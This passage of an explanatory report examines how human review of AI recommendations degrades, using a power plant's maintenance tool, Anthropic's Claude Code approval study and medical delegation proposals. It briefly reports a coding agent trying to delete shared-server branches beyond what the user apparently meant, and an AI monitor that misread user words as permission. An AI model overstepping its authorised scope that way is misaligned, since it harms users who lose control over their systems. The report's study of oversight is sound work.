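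Players generally scored higher with advice and relied on it about as much as its accuracy justified. But their survey answers about how far they accepted the system varied less with its accuracy than their behaviour did. A plant that asks its engineers how much they trust the tool may therefore learn little about how they use it. Unlike the engineers, the players saw the result of each choice immediately, which probably helped them judge the advice.

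### Planting errors safely

The tool makes only about eight real errors in three months, too few to test the engineers quickly, and the plant may not know which recommendations are wrong. The plant can solve both problems with seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows are wrong and places among the real ones without letting them take effect.

ICO's *Human review*, an AI auditing guide from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. The guide also advises organisations to set the sample size and the acceptable error rate in advance.

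At the plant, the safest method is probably to use a real job that is clearly due and change only the recommendation on the screen, much as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes for a test of people who approve coding commands. The vibration trend, oil analysis and inspection report all stay genuine, so nobody has to put false readings into a system that other staff rely on. The procedure might be:

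1. Two engineers from outside the team examine the job without seeing a recommendation. They confirm that it is due and that a reviewer could tell this within 20 minutes.
2. The software shows "postpone" but locks the job's date, so that the service goes ahead even if the reviewer accepts.
3. As soon as the reviewer decides, the software reveals the test. This prevents a reviewer who spots the error from calling out a crew or reporting a fault in the tool.
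4. A named person outside the team checks that the job is still on the schedule.
5. The plant keeps the test out of the model's training data and the ordinary override figures.

The tests should include some correct recommendations that look unusual. Otherwise, engineers could score perfectly by rejecting anything odd. Engineers should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. Managers shouldn't punish anyone for failing a test, because an engineer who fears punishment will reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

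Suppose the engineers catch 12 of 30 seeded errors in three months, or 40%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, shows how much this could owe to luck:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.4, *n* = 30 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval for the share of such errors that the plant's engineers catch runs from roughly 25% to 58%. This range is wide, but all of it is below the 75% in the plant's specification, so the plant has enough evidence to act.

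If the engineers had caught 20 of the 30 seeded errors, the interval would run from 49% to 81%, and the plant couldn't tell whether they had met the standard. Even engineers who catch exactly 75% in the long run would catch 22 or fewer of 30 nearly half the time, which would trigger the investigation the specification requires. The plant could accept these false alarms, since an investigation costs less than a failed bearing, or it could run more tests. To estimate a rate near 40% to within 10 points either way, it would need about 90 seeded errors, which would take nine months at the same pace.

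The tests could instead make the engineers seem more careful than they usually are. In three months they review about 390 cases. If 30 contain seeded errors and the tool is wrong in 2% of the rest, the engineers see about 37 wrong recommendations, or nearly one in ten, compared with one in fifty without the tests. People who keep finding errors may check more closely, so engineers at a plant with no tests might catch fewer than 40%.

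### Comparing practice with the intended level

The plant can begin this comparison before release by running a trial, separate from the real schedule, in which its own engineers review deliberately planted errors. For software agents, Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy case", a developer's evidence that an agent operates at a stated level and no higher. An independent body would test the agent and issue a certificate, which the developer would have to renew if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Such a test can show how often the agent asks for approval, but the approvals are weak evidence that people are deciding if the eventual users don't read the requests.

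Simple counts of human involvement have the same weakness. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, suggests dividing the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. The maintenance tool would score 100% because an engineer must approve every postponement. Cigna's claims system would also have scored 100% for denials, since a doctor signed each one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives a formula for how often a supervisor has to step in, but it counts manual approvals along with corrections, so an engineer who approved everything would appear to step in constantly.

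Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, tries to infer a system's autonomy from what it does. The method is for observers who don't know the system's design, such as someone watching an unfamiliar vehicle. They would record its actions, compare the sequence with a table of human behaviour, and count the edits needed to turn one into the other. The count corresponds to a level from 1 to 5. Pittman treats this level as a minimum, because watching a system can't show the most it could do.

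Pittman doesn't test the proposal. Difference from human behaviour is also a doubtful sign of autonomy, because a driverless car might drive just like a person and a remote operator might steer a drone in ways no pilot would. But Pittman is right that a system's autonomy in use can be higher or lower than its designers stated, and that someone has to observe the system to find out.

For an advisory tool, it is most useful to check whether the decision changes when only the recommendation changes. The plant could show the 30 jobs from its test to similar engineers without any recommendation. Suppose these engineers choose to service 27 on time, while the engineers who saw "postpone" chose to service only 12. The recommendation then appears to have changed the decision on about 15 jobs. The other three that the tested engineers missed were probably difficult.

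The plant can set such results beside its specification. These figures are illustrative:

| What the plant checks | Intended | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Postponements that an engineer approved | All | All |
| Seeded errors caught | At least 75% | 40% |
| Median time per case | At least 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Cases in which the engineer opened the inspection report | All | 45% |
| Jobs postponed without a new decision | None | None |

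The first and last rows match the specification, and an auditor who checked only permissions and signatures would see only those two. The other three show that the tool has considerable autonomy in practice, at least when it is wrong. Its autonomy can also vary between cases, since the same engineers might check every bearing on the main turbine and approve everything else without checking.

Measuring only how often people approve an agent's actions can make oversight appear to decline when it has changed form. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from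 approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they step in at the right moments. In a sample of interruptions, they stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the plant's engineers also went from approving each job to watching the schedule, they would be on the loop rather than in the loop. The plant would have to authorise that change as a higher autonomy level, however well the engineers watched.

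### Warning signs

Ordinary logs contain some signs that engineers have stopped deciding for themselves, and these appear long before a bearing fails. Checks get shorter while the cases stay as hard. Engineers stop opening the oil analysis, or give the same one-line reason for dozens of decisions. Perhaps the most telling sign is an override rate that stays the same when it should change, for example after a retrained model starts making more mistakes.

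The ICO advises organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons. This record can also help an employer under Colorado's rules. The plant should log the reasons for acceptances too, because most missed errors will be in cases the reviewers accepted.

Averages can hide the problem. Twelve catches out of 30 could mean that two engineers each caught 6 of 15, or that one caught 12 and the other none. Similarly, if six checks in ten take 2 minutes and the other four take 47, the average time is 20 minutes but the median is 2. Even the median only measures how long a case was open, and an engineer may have spent part of that time on the phone.

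Any of these measures becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number. Suppose managers decide that a 3% override rate proves the engineers are paying attention, and make it a quota. An engineer can meet it by rejecting 30 of the 1,000 jobs at random. In the worked example, that would catch one or two of the 50 errors but produce the same override and agreement rates as the engineers who caught six. A target for time per case is just as easy to meet by leaving the window open. A test with seeded errors is harder to cheat, as long as engineers can't recognise the errors and the plant also counts how many correct recommendations they reject.

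## What to do when reviewers no longer check

The plant's engineers caught 40% of the seeded errors, although its specification required them to catch 75%. If the tool was also wrong in 2% of its about 360 real recommendations over those three months, it made roughly seven errors, and the engineers probably approved four of them.

The plant can limit the damage before it knows why this happened. The engineer or the shift manager can lower the tool's autonomy level immediately, so that jobs keep their original dates. Someone can also re-examine the postponed jobs that crews haven't done yet. Re-examining 350 jobs at 20 minutes each would take almost 120 hours, so it makes sense to start with those that the engineers approved without opening the inspection report.

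Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating by itself. The plant therefore can't count the engineers' checks in its safety argument until a new test supports them. In the longer term, the plant can restore the review, move approval to a stage that people do check, limit the tool to supplying information, formally let it decide certain cases, or withdraw it.

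### Restoring the review

When similar engineers judged the same 30 test jobs without seeing a recommendation, they chose to service 27 on time. The files evidently contain enough evidence to catch most of the errors, so better checking should help. If those engineers had also caught only 12, giving reviewers more time probably wouldn't help much.

At about six minutes a case, 30 cases take three hours a week, but the specification reserves ten hours for review. The investigator needs to find out what happened to the other seven hours. If a manager has been giving the engineers other work during that time, the plant can stop that. If the engineers had the time and didn't use it, the cause may be what managers reward. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff had the authority and knowledge to override it, but managers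 wanted a high volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

Reminding the engineers to check would take little effort but probably wouldn't be enough. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Green also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than people, then asks the same people to check the machine, which can be harder than doing the task itself.

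More overrides wouldn't prove that reviewers were checking properly again. Green cites evidence that US judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. After changing the working conditions, the plant should therefore repeat its whole test, including the correct recommendations that look unusual.

### How Anthropic replaced approvals in Claude Code

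Anthropic had a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to deleting a database). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, they accepted 97%.

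Most of those commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, but many users were also getting rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which an agent can use to do almost anything. Users who wrote such a rule may only have wanted fewer interruptions, but they gave the agent far more authority than they had considered at any single prompt.

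Anthropic then measured how well people checked approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

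The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89%. Anthropic's published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers were a poor backup for the automated check, catching only 5% of the commands it missed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

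Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in customers letting the agent run longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer might read a command more carefully if it could delete their own database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test is weak evidence of how well the testers or the check would catch subtler ones.

The 89% also doesn't measure how often the check blocks safe actions. In an earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request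 to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the test result, but Anthropic didn't assign users to the two groups at random, and an AI model graded the harm.

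On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's user documentation, newer versions start with it on every plan. The agent can read files and edit most files in its project without a check. The check reviews most other actions and by default blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to live services, among other things. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. While the check is on, the software ignores users' broadest approval rules, so the check covers commands those users had stopped seeing.

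Administrators can switch the mode off, and it isn't the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic had now authorised a delegation that many users had already made informally. Its customers may still not have decided to delegate, since a developer can start in the new mode after seeing only a notice. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) treats authority that comes from default settings, without meaningful user control, as a failure of authorisation. A company that uses Claude Code should therefore choose a mode deliberately and set it for its staff.

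### Approving plans instead of actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. In planning mode, the agent studies the project and describes the changes it intends to make, and normally edits nothing until the user approves. The user makes one decision instead of dozens, based on what they want the software to do, which they know well.

The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but they may do so because they want a different design, and could still miss a dangerous step. A plan can also leave out an important detail. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a project. The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A plan that repeated the user's words would have looked harmless because it wouldn't have specified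 which copies the agent would delete.

At the plant, engineers could review the tool's recommendations at a weekly planning meeting, where they see the whole list alongside the crews' availability. They might notice that the tool had postponed four jobs on one turbine to the same week, but they would be unlikely to notice a loose sensor on a single bearing, so the plant would still need to check individual cases. Before relying on the meeting, the plant should seed the weekly lists with errors to test whether the engineers catch them.

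### Removing the recommendation or the tool

The plant could keep the tool's displays but hide its recommendations. Engineers caught 90% of the seeded errors when they saw no recommendation, so they may decide better if the tool only supplies information. But they would also do more unnecessary work, since without recommendations they postponed only 70% of the jobs the tool would have postponed.

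Withdrawing the tool makes sense if its errors are serious and nobody can reliably catch them. EDPS describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. IBM had relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. A plant can withdraw its tool safely only if engineers can still do the work themselves, which is one reason the specification requires them to plan one case a week without it.

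### Letting an AI decide some cases

A formal delegation doesn't have to cover every case. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that medical AI should decide some cases alone and advise on others, while clinicians decide the rest without it. The hospital and the developer would set the criteria together. They would consider:

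- whether the task suits this approach
- the patient's circumstances
- how much harm a wrong decision could do
- the AI's confidence
- the errors that the AI tends to make
- the errors that people tend to make

Their example is COBIx, a tool that classifies images of tissue samples from the large bowel as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. About 30–40% of such samples are normal, and pathologists spend time confirming this. If COBIx classifies a sample as normal with high confidence, and the doctor who examined the bowel with a camera also saw nothing wrong, the software could issue the report without a pathologist.

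If the camera examination found something abnormal, a pathologist would review the sample however confident COBIx was. Pathologists would also review, with COBIx's help, every sample it classified as abnormal. They would diagnose some transplant patients themselves, because these patients can develop a condition that COBIx hasn't learned to detect. COBIx would therefore act alone only when it classified a sample as normal, which usually means no treatment, and evidence from outside the model agreed. The camera examination provides such evidence, which helps prevent the dangerous mistake of missing a disease.

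Jia and colleagues want evidence that the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Hospitals would then have to follow patients long enough to discover missed disease, and check that the errors don't fall mainly on one group of people. They would also have to review the criteria whenever the developer updated the AI.

They would also need to study the effect on trainee doctors, who usually learn from simple cases first. A trainee who sees hardly any normal samples may come to expect disease and diagnose it too often. Software that handled 30% of samples might also save only 10% of pathologists' time, because normal samples are often the quickest to report.

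Jia and colleagues describe how COBIx could work under this arrangement, but present no trial of it. Two of them co-founded Histofy, the company behind the tool. The paper cites a retrospective study of breast-cancer screening in which an AI reported the scans it was confident were normal and radiologists read the rest. This improved cancer detection by 2.6% and recognition of healthy scans by 1.0% compared with radiologists working alone. *Prescribing Partnership* (2026) tested a related approach on clinical coding, which means assigning standard codes to medical records. Dividing the work according to the AI's uncertainty and the importance of the task raised a combined measure of accuracy from 0.74 to 0.82, with 45% less effort.

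Many people in medicine remain unconvinced. Specialists interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) wanted tight limits on AI autonomy even for paperwork. One warned that an AI entering patients' histories into permanent records without human oversight would eventually make mistakes that severely affected lives. *Beyond autonomy*, an opinion article in a radiology journal, argues for keeping clinical judgement with doctors. It cites a study in which combining the best individual AI agents reduced diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%, which is a good reason to test the combined system rather than its parts.

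### What a formal delegation needs

The power plant could divide its bearing jobs in a similar way, using oil tests in place of the camera examination. Under the earlier illustrative figures, a clean oil sample lowers the chance that a recommendation to postpone is wrong from 2% to about 0.4%. The tool could postpone the jobs with clean samples by itself, while crews serviced bearings with metal particles in their oil on the original date.

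Mateescu sets five conditions for legitimate delegation to AI agents. They could apply to the plant like this:

| Condition | At the plant |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The safety committee approves the delegation in writing, under the rules for raising the tool's autonomy level, and can revoke it. |
| Bounded scope | The tool may postpone work only on bearings that crews can reach at any time, after a recent clean oil sample, and never past the maximum service interval. |
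| Intelligible oversight | A log records each postponement with the readings and the laboratory result behind it. |
| Contestability | Any engineer or technician can restore a job's original date immediately. |
| Preservation of human skills | Engineers plan a random selection of these jobs themselves every week. |

The plant would also need to name someone responsible for the delegated decisions. A commentary in AJMC (2025) argues that someone must be responsible for the choice when an automated decision does harm, and that the line between what people delegate and what they keep "cannot be left to drift". At the plant, this could be the reliability manager, who would have crews open a random sample of the bearings whose maintenance was postponed and suspend the delegation if too many were worn. For decisions about people, the responsible person would also have to check whether the law requires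 a human to decide.

The plant needs stronger evidence to let the tool decide than it needed to let the tool advise. If a wrong postponement costs 100 times as much as an unneeded job, as before, the tool should postpone a job only when the chance of error is below about 1%. The plant would need 299 test cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that the chance is that low.

### Comparing the options

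The plant can now compare its options using the same costs, over a year with 1,560 recommendations, of which 31 are wrong. The calculation assumes that engineers catch real errors as often as seeded ones, and that restoring the review wouldn't make them reject more correct recommendations.

| Option | Wrong postponements | Unneeded jobs | Cost, to the nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the review as it is | 18.7 | 34 | 1,900 |
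| Restore the review to 75% | 7.8 | 34 | 800 |
| Show information only | 3.1 | 440 | 800 |
| Let the tool decide if the oil is clean, and do other jobs on time | 6.2 | 76 | 700 |
| Let the tool decide every case | 31.2 | 0 | 3,100 |
| Withdraw the tool and do every job on time | 0 | 1,529 | 1,500 |

Leaving the review as it is costs more than withdrawing the tool, and authorising the tool to decide everything costs the most. The three cheapest options are too close to rank, and their order depends on figures the plant knows only roughly, such as the share of failing bearings the laboratory detects. The table assumes 80%, but at 50% the partial delegation would cost about 1,600, more than having no tool.

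The table leaves out engineers' time. Reviewing every recommendation properly takes 520 hours a year, and the partial delegation would save most of that. The table also has no row for moving approval to a weekly meeting, because the plant hasn't measured how many errors people would catch there.

### The dispute over human oversight

Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found the same two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't do the checking the policies expect. Requiring oversight can then make a flawed tool seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the people operating it. For example, police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

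Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a score that predicts reoffending, but upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. There is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. If it may change one, the court has to ask whether the score is good enough to do so, and a judge's power to ignore the score doesn't answer that question.

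Green proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show through experiments that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the plan. If an agency trusts an algorithm only because people will frequently override it, Green thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

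Green would give algorithms a larger role when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Whether a bearing will last until October is mostly a prediction, so a trustworthy tool could make most of these decisions, and too much human involvement might make them worse. But Green's criteria for trustworthiness include openness about the code, the training data and the development process, so an opaque model from a vendor that withholds these wouldn't qualify. In that case, the engineers should decide, and use the tool only as far as tests show that it helps them.

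Green writes about governments, but the plant's safety committee could require the same justification. After the test, the committee would have to reconsider its approval, because it had accepted the tool assuming that the engineers' checks worked. Green also asks for continued monitoring after adoption.

Others argue that people should keep some decisions even if an AI would decide better. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) considers high-stakes decisions by people such as judges and doctors, who have duties to those they decide about. Susienka argues that someone facing life in prison or the refusal of life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for them. Susienka thinks handing the decision to an AI degrades the dignity of both the person responsible for it and the person it affects, even if experts agree with the AI's answer.

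This argument would rule out delegating many denials of medical care, however accurate the software, but it gives little reason to keep a reviewer who doesn't check the cases. Cigna's doctors can't have appreciated what each denial meant for the patient when they signed them in batches. The argument also has little relevance to individual maintenance jobs, because the plant doesn't owe recognition to a machine part. The people whom a turbine failure might affect need the plant to make safe decisions, and having an engineer sign each one may not make them safer.

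The plant could authorise software to choose a service date, but it would still be responsible for the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, states that the organisation licensed to run a plant keeps the main responsibility for safety and that this "cannot be delegated". The plant would have to verify the tool and keep competent staff, and it couldn't excuse a failed bearing by blaming the vendor or the engineer who signed.

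Jia and colleagues worry that a clinician can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for an AI's error without understanding the system well enough to evaluate its output. They think letting the AI decide some cases alone could protect clinicians, but that the blame might then fall on whoever audits those cases. The plant has the same problem if it names the reliability manager as owner. The manager needs the authority to suspend the tool and enough staff to inspect the bearings, and without them would be as powerless as the previous reviewer.
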